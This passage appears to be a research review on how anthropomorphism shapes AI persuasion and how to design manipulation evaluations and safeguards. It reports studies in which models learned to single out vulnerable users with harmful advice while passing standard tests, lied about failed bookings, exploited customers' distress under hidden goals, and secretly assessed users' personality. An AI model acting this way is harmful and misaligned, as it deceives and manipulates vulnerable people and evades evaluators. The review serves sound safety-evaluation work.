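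In a companion study, 1,506 other people had a single session. A month later, the version they had talked to made no detectable difference to their belief that AI is conscious. Jacobs and colleagues did find effects of brief exposure, but they measured them much sooner, so the results don't conflict. An impression formed in a few minutes may fade unless further conversations renew it.

Perceived mind can also fall with use, apparently even as people become more attached to the AI. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week study, participants' feeling that the AI understood and was aware of their thoughts fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose over the same period. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) likewise found growing attachment over five weeks among people who used AI for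 emotional support.

Kirk and colleagues also had the AI try to change participants' moral judgments and charitable donations each week, and plan to report the results separately. Those results could show whether the versions of the AI that raised perceived consciousness were also more persuasive.

### When somebody becomes convinced

Some chatbot users have had mental health crises, and clinicians may meet patients with delusions about a conscious AI. Case reports can show that these delusions occur and how they developed. But to show that a tendency to anthropomorphize made the patients vulnerable, researchers would need to compare them with people who used chatbots as much and stayed well.

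Suppose a psychiatrist describes 20 patients who became convinced that a chatbot was conscious, and 14 of them (70%) say they have always seen minds in objects. These cases alone can't show whether the trait is more common among such patients than among equally heavy users without delusions. If 70% of those users say the same, the trait doesn't distinguish the two groups. If only 35% do, the odds of having the trait are about 4.3 times higher among the patients.

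Timing is a problem here too, because a person who now believes a chatbot is alive may remember their childhood toys differently, and a questionnaire given during the illness may measure the delusion. Heavy use could be an early symptom, for example in somebody who has stopped sleeping and talks to a chatbot all night. Clinicians are also more likely to write up a case where the AI plays a dramatic part.

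The impression that an AI is conscious is, by itself, a weak warning sign of delusion. Kirk and colleagues cite global surveys in which about a third of people said an AI had seemed conscious to them, and very few of them can be delusional.

Trials like Guingrich and Graziano's are too small to detect rare delusions. Guingrich and Graziano found that the 31 more psychologically vulnerable people in the chatbot group reported no greater social impact than the other 47, but a group of 78 would probably include nobody who developed such a delusion. If one heavy user in 10,000 developed one each year, researchers would have to follow 100,000 heavy users for a year to see about ten cases. A more practical design would compare patients who had delusions with healthy users who spent as many hours with chatbots, and ask relatives what both groups were like beforehand.

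### The feedback loop

Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, propose that perceived mind is both a cause and a result of how people use chatbots. People who expect a mind talk to the chatbot as if it had one, and its replies then confirm the expectation:

trait anthropomorphism → perceived mind → more personal questions → more humanlike replies → more perceived mind

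Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. One of his questions to LaMDA began by assuming that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. One case can only illustrate the loop, but there is some experimental evidence for its parts.

Expectations can make people see minds that aren't there. In a virtual reality experiment that Reinecke and colleagues describe, participants searched a forest for other beings. There were none, but participants led to expect a 95% chance of meeting one reported more than those led to expect a 5% chance. The topic of conversation also matters. When Kirk and colleagues assigned topics at random, emotional conversations made AI seem 5 points more conscious than political ones did. In separate tests of their model, the warmer versions were more sycophantic, so a warm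 chatbot may be more likely to agree with a user who suggests that it has feelings.

Such a loop could turn a small difference in trait scores into a larger difference in perceived mind. Suppose one user initially rates a chatbot's mind 4 points higher than another user. If the resulting difference in their conversations widens the gap by 2 points in the first week, and by half as much in each week after that, the gap levels off at 8 points. More generally, if the first week adds g times the initial gap and each later week adds g times the previous week's increase, the gap levels off at 4/(1 − g) points when g is below 1 and grows without limit when g is 1 or more.

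For most people, g seems to be well below 1. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the degree to which participants saw the AI as a friend or a tool had, on average, settled by the end of the first week. A few people's perceptions could still have kept growing.

Belief changes could feed the same loop. A user who sees intelligence in a chatbot could accept its argument, and then see more intelligence in it because the argument was good. Loneliness might also feed the loop. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four countries, in which loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots, and using them seemed to make people lonelier.

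### When to give the questionnaires

To separate these directions, researchers have to measure trait anthropomorphism before participants first talk to the AI in the study, because even a general tendency can shift with circumstances. In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016), people anthropomorphized less after a reminder of a close, supportive relationship. If a month with a companion chatbot also changes the score, a questionnaire given afterward will partly measure the chatbot's effects.

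Perceived mind needs repeated measurement, because it can change after every conversation.

| When | What to measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several days before the first conversation | Trait anthropomorphism, loneliness and experience with AI | The study's AI can't have affected the answers, and participants are less likely to connect them with the conversation. |
| Just before each conversation | Perceived intelligence, perceived experience and current belief | This shows how much mind people saw before the AI tried to persuade them. |
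| Just after each conversation | Belief first, then perceived mind | Questions about the AI's mind can't influence the belief rating. |
| Some weeks after the last conversation | Belief and perceived mind | This shows whether either change lasted. |

With two conversations, M₁ and M₂ can stand for perceived mind just before each one, and B₁ and B₂ for the change in belief during each one. The two directions are then

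M₂ = a₀ + a₁M₁ + a₂B₁ + error

B₂ = c₀ + c₁B₁ + c₂M₂ + error

If a₂ is positive, people who changed their beliefs more in the first conversation saw more mind in the AI afterwards than their earlier rating would predict. If c₂ is positive, people who saw more mind in the AI before the second conversation changed their beliefs more during it. Both can be positive, as the loop implies. Asking about an AI's mind may make people think about it, so a random half of participants should skip the early questions.

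These equations show which change came first, but not whether it caused the other, since a person who is tired or distracted for a week might give lower ratings on everything. Establishing cause requires random assignment, with a separate experiment for each direction. To test whether perceived mind affects belief, researchers can vary the AI's warmth and keep its arguments the same. To test whether persuasion affects perceived mind, they can vary the strength of the arguments and keep the warmth the same.

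A strong argument can make an AI look intelligent even to someone who doesn't change their mind, which complicates the second experiment. To control for this, researchers could show the same arguments to people who already fully agree with the conclusion. If perceived intelligence rises as much in this group, the quality of the arguments explains the rise, rather than the change of belief.

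## Sampling people and simulated users for safety evaluations

AI developers and government testers now check whether AI models can manipulate people, and some have recruited thousands of participants for this. They mostly report averages, so they can miss a small group of people who are much easier to influence. Many evaluators also replace the user with a second language model, which is cheaper and safer but can't show how much a real person's beliefs would change.

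### What developers and governments test

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), among the most detailed studies, recruited 10,101 people in the US, UK and India through crowd-working platforms and tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, then either talked with the model for at least five turns or, in the control group, read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards they could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

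The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Results in India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the average depended on where the researchers recruited participants. They asked about AI literacy and trust in AI only after the conversation, which could have changed the answers. Their main analyses compare domains and countries rather than people with different traits.

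The study's measure of belief change also leaves out how far people moved, which matters for finding a small group. It records only whether people crossed the midpoint toward the model's side or, if they already leaned that way, whether their view grew stronger, so a move from 49 to 51 counts the same as a move from 10 to 90.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run several large experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) recruited UK crowd-workers and collected nine demographic and political details about each, such as age and party, to personalize the AI's arguments. Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the UK census and asked about earlier use of AI for company or emotional support. A third of the 2,028 people in their four-week trial had used it that way in the past year, and 4% did so daily. With only about 80 daily users,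 or 16 for each of the five versions of the AI, even a trial this large provides little evidence about whether a warm AI affects daily users differently from other people.

Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, explains why the institute prefers randomized trials with people. An automated test can detect persuasive arguments in an AI's replies, but how well those arguments work depends on the reader and their prior beliefs. The institute also works with simulated users. It helped develop SIM-VAIL, which the University of Oxford describes as a way to test how chatbots respond to users with simulated vulnerabilities such as depression, mania or psychosis.

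OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests with simulated users, who try to draw out bad replies in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. One user characteristic, being under 18, has its own set of tests. These benchmarks measure the model's behavior and don't measure any person's beliefs.

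Anthropic published *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* in April 2024. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, instead measures whether a model tries to persuade a simulated user of something harmful, regardless of whether the attempt would work. In an update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 made the attempt less than 10% of the time on clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

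How often a model uses manipulative tactics is worth measuring, but it is a poor guide to how much the model influences people. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use such tactics, 30.3% of its replies about public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The two versions often changed people's beliefs and actions about equally, and conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less persuasive.

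None of these evaluations appears to have scored participants on anthropomorphism, and few analyze any other trait. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an academic study, comes closer. It tested whether an AI's effect on petition signing and other actions depended on how much people had supported the petition beforehand. Its control group chatted about neutral topics such as recycling, so the same analysis would work for a trait score.

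*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) examined six characteristics, including age, gender and education. Only political affiliation had a significant effect. Republicans had 60% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view. But some participants debated another human rather than an AI, so the result may reflect who changes their views in debates generally. With six characteristics tested, it could also be a false positive.

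### How an average hides a small group

Suppose an AI shifts the beliefs of 5% of users by 20 points and those of the other 95% by 2 points. The average shift is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9 points. An evaluator who saw only this average would probably call the AI weakly persuasive, even though the beliefs of one user in 20 changed substantially.

A random sample of 200 people would contain about 10 from the small group. If individual shifts have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, the standard error of that group's average is 25/√10, or 7.9 points, so the estimate could easily be 5 or 35. The group would also be hard to detect from the overall spread, since it raises the SD only from 25 to 25.3.

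*Oversampling* means making a small group a larger share of the sample than it is of the population. If the evaluator recruits 100 people from each group, the standard error for the small group falls to 25/√100, or 2.5 points. Finding 100 people from a group that makes up 5% of the population requires screening about 2,000.

The plain average of this sample would be 11 points, almost four times too high, because half the sample now comes from the small group. To correct it, the evaluator weights each group by its share of the population. If W is a group's population share, ȳ its average shift, s its standard deviation and n the number of people recruited from it, then

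population average = W₁ȳ₁ + W₂ȳ₂

standard error = √(W₁²s₁²/n₁ + W₂²s₂²/n₂)

The first line gives 2.9 again. The second gives 2.4, compared with 1.8 for a random sample of 200, so the evaluator learns more about the small group and slightly less about everybody together. Some statistics programs require a weight for each person, which is W divided by the group's share of the sample. Here the weight is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for each member of the small group and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for everyone else.

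An uneven split is often a better bargain:

| | Random 200 | 100 and 100 | 50 and 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from the small group | About 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Standard error, small group | 7.9 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Standard error, population average | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| People to screen | 200 | About 2,000 | About 1,000 |

Taking 50 people from the small group halves the screening and costs almost nothing in precision for the population.

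These figures assume that nobody's rating would have changed without the AI. In a real study, half of each group should be controls, which doubles every standard error. A random sample of 200 then has about a 20% chance of detecting the 18-point difference between the groups, while a sample of 100 people from each group has about a 72% chance. Reaching the usual 80% chance takes about 121 people from each group.

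### Choosing a trait and a cut-off

The invented case unrealistically assumes that the evaluator can tell who belongs to the susceptible 5%. Nobody can screen for susceptibility directly, so an evaluator has to screen for a proxy such as trait anthropomorphism and hope that susceptible people are common among high scorers.

Suppose the top 5% of scorers on a questionnaire are four times as likely as the average person to be susceptible. Even with such a strong predictor, only 20% of the high scorers would be susceptible. If susceptible people shift by 20 points and others by 2, the high scorers' average shift would be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6 points, compared with 2.8 for everyone else. Detecting that difference in a study with a control group would take nearly 5,000 people from each group, and finding enough high scorers would mean screening nearly 100,000.

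So the choice of trait deserves more thought than the sampling scheme. Current evidence favors three measures over the IDAQ's total score: the IDAQ's technology questions, a measure of trust in language models, and ratings of how much intelligence and experience people see in the AI they will talk to. Screening takes a few minutes per person, so evaluators can easily include several of these, but they should name one in advance as the basis for oversampling.

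A cut-off at the top 5% is also hard to defend when the scores are imprecise. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and scores follow a bell curve, about four in ten people who score in the top 5% have true scores below that range. A cut-off at the top 20% is less sensitive to measurement error, and the evaluator needs to screen only five people for each high scorer. The cut-off should come from an earlier sample of the general population, because the top fifth of a paid panel may score differently from the top fifth of the country.

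### Who joins a paid panel

Most of these studies recruit from online panels, whose members answer surveys for money. They are used to screens and instructions, and some have probably taken part in other AI experiments. The panels are likely to miss people who avoid technology and people in a crisis.

Weighting can correct the mix of people in a panel, but it can't add people who never joined. If a panel has too few people over 70, an evaluator can give each older member more weight, but a 75-year-old who does online surveys every day may respond to a chatbot quite differently from a 75-year-old who has never used one. A sample that matches the census on age, sex and ethnicity has the same limitation, because it may not match the population on anthropomorphism or loneliness.

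It helps to recruit some participants outside the panel, for example by post or through clinics and community groups, and compare their trait scores and belief shifts with the panel's. If the two samples differ, the evaluator should report them separately, because a weighted average would hide the difference. Akbulut and colleagues' results for India are a good reason to report each country separately too.

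### Consent and debriefing

Manipulation studies usually involve some deception, since people who know exactly what the researchers are testing may behave differently. In the DeepMind study, participants in the finance task thought they were trying out an investment platform, and the nonprofits that other participants could donate to did not exist. Afterwards, everyone watched a video, read an explanation and had to complete a quiz that checked their understanding. An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics oversaw the work.

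A study that oversamples people who may be easy to mislead should expose them to less risk than a general study would, so invented products and low-stakes claims are better than real medical advice. The consent form can say that the AI may argue for one side and may be wrong, without mentioning anthropomorphism. Kirk and colleagues also monitored participants' welfare throughout their trial, and any study lasting more than a day should do the same.

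Excluding people with mental health conditions protects them but leaves the study with no data on a group that may be at particular risk. A reasonable compromise is to start with mild topics and participants who are well, and include others only with clinical support and after the first results show little distress.

In the debriefing, researchers should correct every false claim the AI made and ask participants to rate their belief again, to check whether the correction worked. They should also explain how they chose participants. Saying "We invited people with a range of views about machines" is true and kind. Telling people that they scored high on a vulnerability scale could upset them and would claim more than the evidence supports.

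### When the trait makes no difference

If the trait turns out not to matter, the evaluator should publish that result as prominently as a positive one. The report should give the estimated difference between the groups, its 95% interval and the smallest difference that would have mattered.

Suppose high scorers shift 1 point more than everyone else. With 100 people from each group, half of them controls, the 95% interval runs from about −13 to 15 points. That result is inconclusive, so it wouldn't justify calling the trait irrelevant. With 1,000 from each group, the interval runs from about −3 to 5, which rules out the kind of 18-point difference that would justify special attention.

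The weighted average remains valid either way, so the study still measures the AI's overall effect. The evaluator can then drop the oversampling from the next evaluation and spend the money on something else. If another trait reaches significance in the same data, the evaluator should label that result exploratory.

### Models that learned to single out a few users

An AI's own behavior can differ between users, which gives evaluators a second reason to look beyond averages. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. The researchers made 98% of the users reward sound advice and 2% reward encouragement to give in.

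The model learned to tell the two kinds of user apart, encouraging the 2% and giving the rest appropriate advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). That is unsurprising if those tests included nobody who resembled the 2%. Even a test with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of including none of them.

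Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. In a separate ticket-booking task, the researchers used another model to filter out problematic conversations. The trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues simulated all the users in their experiment. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write backgrounds for the vulnerable users, implying that they were gullible or overdependent and easy to convince. These backgrounds probably made them easier to recognize than real people would be, although the researchers report that the targeting persisted when the trained model had no such description. The experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce targeting if some users reward harmful advice.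 It does not show how many people would do so, or whether those people tend to anthropomorphize.

Later work found something similar without any special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and a hidden instruction to steer customers toward an option that the model would not have recommended on its own. Some customers disclosed a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now," while others sent the same message with the opposite statement. Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do it.

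The matched messages make it possible to measure targeting separately from general pushiness:

targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal)ᵥᵤₗₙₑᵣₐᵦₗₑ − (rate with goal − rate without goal)꜀ₒₙₜᵣₒₗ

Here the rate is the share of replies that use the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure. Across the nine open-source models, targeting was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money worries. Customers who said they understood little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they understood it, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. An evaluator therefore can't safely guess which vulnerability a model will exploit. Targeting isn't inevitable, since GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies.

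Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, not what customers would have done. But evaluators could easily adapt the method to study anthropomorphism. They could send an AI two messages that are identical except that the first includes "I feel like you really understand me" and the second "I know you're just a program". If an AI with a hidden goal used more emotional pressure after the first message, evaluators would have found a risk before exposing anybody to it.

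### Writing a simulated user

A *persona* is the description that tells a language model what kind of user to play. For a user high in anthropomorphism, it should describe what the person does and feels, in the manner of the plainer questionnaires. For example:

> You are a 41-year-old bookkeeper in Leeds. You thank your phone for directions, and you apologized to your old car before you sold it. When a chatbot says it is glad to help, you believe it. You are unsure whether rent controls work and rate your support for them at 50 out of 100.

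The low-anthropomorphism version would keep the same job, city and opinion, but this persona would see the phone and car as just tools and "glad to help" as wording that a company chose. Neither version should mention being trusting, lonely or easy to persuade. Williams and colleagues could write gullibility into their personas because they were studying how a model responds to gullible users. If an evaluator did the same to test whether anthropomorphism makes people gullible, the simulated users would be gullible because they were instructed to be.

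Language models also tend to make unrealistic users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that they were often too wordy and polite, though giving them a user profile helped. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that simulated users volunteer details before anyone asks, whereas real people tend to hold back. It proposes releasing personal information in stages, depending on how the AI behaves. People who see a mind in a chatbot might confide in it sooner, and a simulated user who tells everything in the first message would erase that difference.

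In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) gave the simulator three real messages to imitate for the user's side, along with random facts such as a mood, a hobby or a distraction. They had to ask for "short", "very short" or "extremely short" messages to get realistic lengths. They also reused the same opening messages across all the chatbot behaviors, so that differences between conversations came from what followed.

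### What researchers have checked against people

A simulation can be realistic in one way and not in another, so it matters what researchers compared with real people. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user to hold hundreds of five-turn conversations with each of four AI systems. Other language models then looked for humanlike behaviors in the replies, and the researchers used a simple count for words like "I". To check whether these behaviors matter to people, the researchers had 1,101 participants talk with either a very humanlike or a minimally humanlike AI and compared how they perceived it. This tests whether the list of behaviors is a good one, but not whether the simulated user behaved like a person.

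In *CompanionSim*, Anthis and colleagues generated 2,240 conversations, with one model playing both the user and the chatbot. They asked 628 people in the US and 3,646 people in four countries about these conversations and 70 real ones. Raters in the US study found the chatbots slightly more natural in the simulated conversations than in the real ones, by 0.23 points on a 5-point scale.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Thirty of the 70 real conversations came from a collection of dialogues between two humans, and 39 came from a forum for Replika users, where people may post the strangest exchanges. The raters also judged how natural the chatbot seemed, not the user, so the chatbot could seem natural even if the simulated user was nothing like a real one.

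The differences between raters are more informative. On average, raters found chatbots less likable and less trustworthy when they acted like companions, for example by claiming feelings or a relationship with the user. In the US study, this reaction was stronger among women and older people. Frequent AI users rated all the chatbots as more humanlike, which again goes against Epley and colleagues' theory. But the raters were reading somebody else's conversation, and a chatbot's "my darling" may seem more ridiculous when it is addressed to a stranger than when it is addressed to you. Anthis and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

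Experts can also check whether simulated users are realistic. For *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees each interviewed simulated patients for 15 minutes and rated their realism. A clinician can notice when a simulated patient with depression sounds wrong, but it is much harder to judge whether a real patient would have changed their mind after the same argument.

Simulated users can change how the tested AI behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced participants with simulated ones, Gemini used manipulative tactics in its replies more often, probably because the simulated participants talked differently. So rates measured in simulated conversations, even rates of the AI's own behavior, can't be applied directly to real conversations.

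### Why a simulated belief shift is not evidence

An evaluator could ask a simulated user to rate a claim before and after a conversation, just as in a human study. Suppose a persona high in anthropomorphism shifts its rating by 15 points and a persona low in anthropomorphism shifts by 5. The 10-point gap is a language model's prediction of how two kinds of people would react. That prediction may come from psychology papers in the model's training data or from novels that portray people who talk to their cars as naive and trusting, and the result doesn't show which.

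Running the simulation 10,000 times would shrink the standard error almost to zero, but it would only measure more precisely how simulated users respond, which may differ from how people do. Using a different model to play the user, or changing a few words of the persona, could change the result. Simulated users also lack long-held opinions, friends who share them and the chance to look something up later, all of which could affect whether a real person's belief changes and whether the change lasts.

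Testing whether such simulations work requires running the same conversations with people whose trait scores are known, then checking whether the simulation predicts how much more the high scorers' beliefs shift. A simulation can get the average shift right and still get the difference between people wrong. No one appears to have run this test for anthropomorphism. Even a successful test would cover only the topics and models in it, so evaluators would have to repeat it as models change.

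### A protocol

An evaluator can use simulated users to look for suspicious behavior in the AI and then recruit people to measure its effect.

1. **Write down the question.** Name the AI, the kind of claim, the trait and the smallest extra shift among high scorers that would matter, such as 5 points out of 100. Register the analysis before collecting data.
2. **Test the AI with matched personas.** Run each conversation with a high, a low and an unspecified level of anthropomorphism, both with and without an instruction to persuade. Score only the AI's replies: how often it claims feelings, applies pressure or makes false statements. Repeat the test with a different model playing the user.
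3. **Screen people several days before the main study.** Measure the chosen trait along with age, experience with AI, trust in language models and need for cognition. Put the questions among unrelated ones so that participants don't guess the purpose.
4. **Invite the sample.** Take high scorers above a cut-off fixed in advance, and a random selection of everyone else. If shifts have an SD of 17 points, detecting an extra 5 points takes about 725 people from each group. With a cut-off at the top 20%, that means screening about 3,600, plus extra for those who don't come back.
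5. **Randomize within each group.** Assign half to a persuasive conversation and half to an unrelated one. Use true and false claims about which people are undecided, and avoid any that could lead to harm before the debriefing.
6. **Measure beliefs and actions.** Take ratings before and after the conversation, then offer a small real choice, such as keeping or donating a bonus. Ask what kind of mind people saw in the AI only after the final rating.
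7. **Debrief and follow up.** Correct false claims, check that people understood the correction and measure the belief again. Contact participants a month later, and give them a way to report distress in the meantime.
8. **Analyze the groups and the population.** Report each group's shift compared with its own controls, the difference between the groups with its interval, and the weighted average. Test true and false claims separately.
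9. **Publish what would let others check the result.** Include the personas, the screening questions, the number of people who dropped out of each group, and every trait tested, whether or not it mattered. Keep the simulated results in a separate table from the human ones.

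## How well a trait score could direct safeguards

Developers could give extra protection only to people who score high in anthropomorphism, but at the correlations found so far, most of those people would not be especially susceptible. If the trait correlates at 0.2 with susceptibility, about five in six of the people flagged by their scores would fall outside the most susceptible tenth. Telling people what the AI is trying to do is the best-tested way to reduce its persuasive effect, and it requires no information about the user.

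Six safeguards could vary from person to person: reminders that the user is talking to an AI, a less humanlike style, prompts to check sources, limits on emotional language, breaks, and referral to human help. No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of them works differently in people who score high on the IDAQ.

### Reminders and disclosures

New York and California already ask companies to remind users that chatbots are not real, according to Milwaukee public radio station WUWM. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested an AI label with 1,500 UK adults, each of whom discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no label. Another saw a card and a banner identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including one to hide its persuasive goal.

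Opinions moved by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 with it. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. In every group, 98% or 99% of people knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Showing people the instructions reduced the shift to 6.3 points.

By contrast, in *Just the Facts*, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference to the drop in conspiracy beliefs. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card may have worked better because it revealed an attempt at concealment, but their experiment can't separate the effect of revealing this from the effect of the rest of the card. The disclosure may also have led some people to discount good arguments, since the chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence.

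An AI label seems no more promising for people high in anthropomorphism. Somebody can know a chatbot is an AI and still believe it has feelings, and the label doesn't address that belief. Such reminders may even worsen distress in people who are already isolated, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The risk probably depends on the subject of the conversation and may be lower when the conversation is less emotional, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. The warning is plausible, but an opinion paper can't show how often such harm occurs.

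### Changing how the AI talks

The evidence for using a less humanlike style as a safeguard is mixed. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues' experiment on fact-checking, warmth made people agree more with wrong answers. But in *Personalized to Persuade*, another experiment by the same three researchers, the plain assistant reduced people's confidence in experts the most. A plain style might therefore protect people from some errors but make them more open to a one-sided argument.

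Kirk and colleagues measured reliance in their four-week trial by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. Reliance was 2.7 points lower on a 100-point scale with colder versions than with warmer ones, and people found both equally helpful. But attachment was highest with the moderately warm version and lower with the warmest, so a developer who toned down a very warm chatbot could make people more attached to it.

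A very cold style can also backfire. Of the participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the study, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

The cues that make a chatbot seem human are also hard to remove. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% its response speed, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. A chatbot that never claims to have feelings but replies quickly and coherently would still have the cues that people mentioned most.

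Limits on emotional language might reduce reliance less than their supporters hope. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, discussing emotional topics rather than politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of a warmer style. A company could ban endearments and claims of feeling without changing what people talk about. The trial also varied emotional language together with humor, personal stories and other cues, so it doesn't isolate the effect of emotional language.

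Some emotional language may lower trust without a ban, since Anthis and colleagues' raters, who read other people's conversations, trusted chatbots less when the chatbots acted like companions. In the US study, participants also trusted chatbots less as sources of information when the chatbots pointed out that they were AI.

### Checking, breaks and human help

Prompts to check sources work only if people act on them. McVerry reports that in Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health advice, a warning icon did not help, but people who clicked a button to check the information were less likely to accept false claims.

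Every question in Yazan and colleagues' fact-checking experiment had a web search button beside it, so people who never checked an answer might also ignore a prompt to check. A prompt would be redundant for people who always checked, some of whom wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Prior trust in chatbots seems to predict who never checks and who always checks better than anthropomorphism does, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have affected it.

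Checking a claim can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five earlier experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. A prompt that leads to a reliable source should be safer than one that leads to search results.

In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, but the evidence that breaks help is indirect. Fang and colleagues' study linked longer use to emotional dependence, but participants chose how long to talk, so it doesn't show that breaks would help. Breaks might also be hardest on the people they are meant to protect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

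Referring users to human help has an obvious purpose in a crisis, whether or not it changes beliefs, but it looks like a weak way to make people see less of a mind in the AI. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) instructed some chatbots to encourage independence and point users to people and resources in their lives. This barely changed how often users treated the chatbot as having a mind. All the users were language models, though, so real people might respond differently.

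### What a correlation of 0.2 can do

Suppose a developer gives 1,000 users an anthropomorphism questionnaire and flags the 100 highest scorers, hoping to find the 100 users most susceptible to the AI's influence. Assume that the trait and susceptibility each follow a bell curve, their relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, and their correlation is 0.2.

The flagged people average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the trait. With a correlation of 0.2, their expected susceptibility is only 0.2 × 1.75, or 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. The most susceptible tenth starts at 1.28. Individuals vary around their expected susceptibility with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.2²), or 0.98, so a typical flagged person has to be

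(1.28 − 0.35) / 0.98 = 0.95

standard deviations more susceptible than expected to reach the top tenth. About 17% of people on a bell curve are that far above its center. Averaging over all the flagged people, instead of using a typical one, also gives about 17%.

Of the 100 people flagged, 17 are among the 100 most susceptible, compared with 10 if the developer flagged people at random. The other 83 flagged people are not in that group, and the developer misses 83 people who are. Even if the developer flagged half of all users, it would miss more than a third of the most susceptible people.

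| Correlation with susceptibility | Comparable finding | Most susceptible people among 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choosing people at random | 10 |
| 0.06 | Highest plausible link between the IDAQ and accepting an AI's answers | 12 |
| 0.2 | The IDAQ and wanting a robot pet (0.21) | 17 |
| 0.33 | Favorable stereotype of machines and belief change, both measured after a debate | 23 |
| 0.5 | None for belief change | 32 |
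| 0.75 | None for belief change | 51 |

Even the 0.2 row overstates how well the IDAQ could direct safeguards, because wanting a robot pet is not the same as being susceptible to persuasion. The 0.06 row is a better guide on current evidence, though it comes from quick factual questions.

These figures could be too pessimistic, because belief change in a single conversation is a noisy measure of how susceptible someone usually is, and that noise weakens its correlation with any trait. If only half the variation in measured belief change came from stable differences between people, an observed correlation of 0.2 would mean a correlation of about 0.28 with stable susceptibility. The developer would then find 21 of the 100 most susceptible people instead of 17.

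The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, since somebody just outside the top tenth is almost as susceptible as somebody just inside it and may benefit almost as much. But most of the 83 people flagged by mistake are not close to the top tenth, because at a correlation of 0.2 the flagged group is only slightly more susceptible than everyone else.

### Inferring a trait from chat messages

A company could try to estimate users' anthropomorphism from what they type instead of giving them a questionnaire. No published study appears to have estimated IDAQ scores this way. The closest evidence is on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, where accuracy depends heavily on whether the chatbot tries to draw out the information.

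In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then fill in a personality questionnaire. The model's estimates correlated with people's own scores at 0.44 on average when the researchers had told it to assess personality secretly, 0.22 when it only got to know the user, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. People found the conversation just as pleasant when the chatbot was secretly assessing them as when it was only getting to know them.

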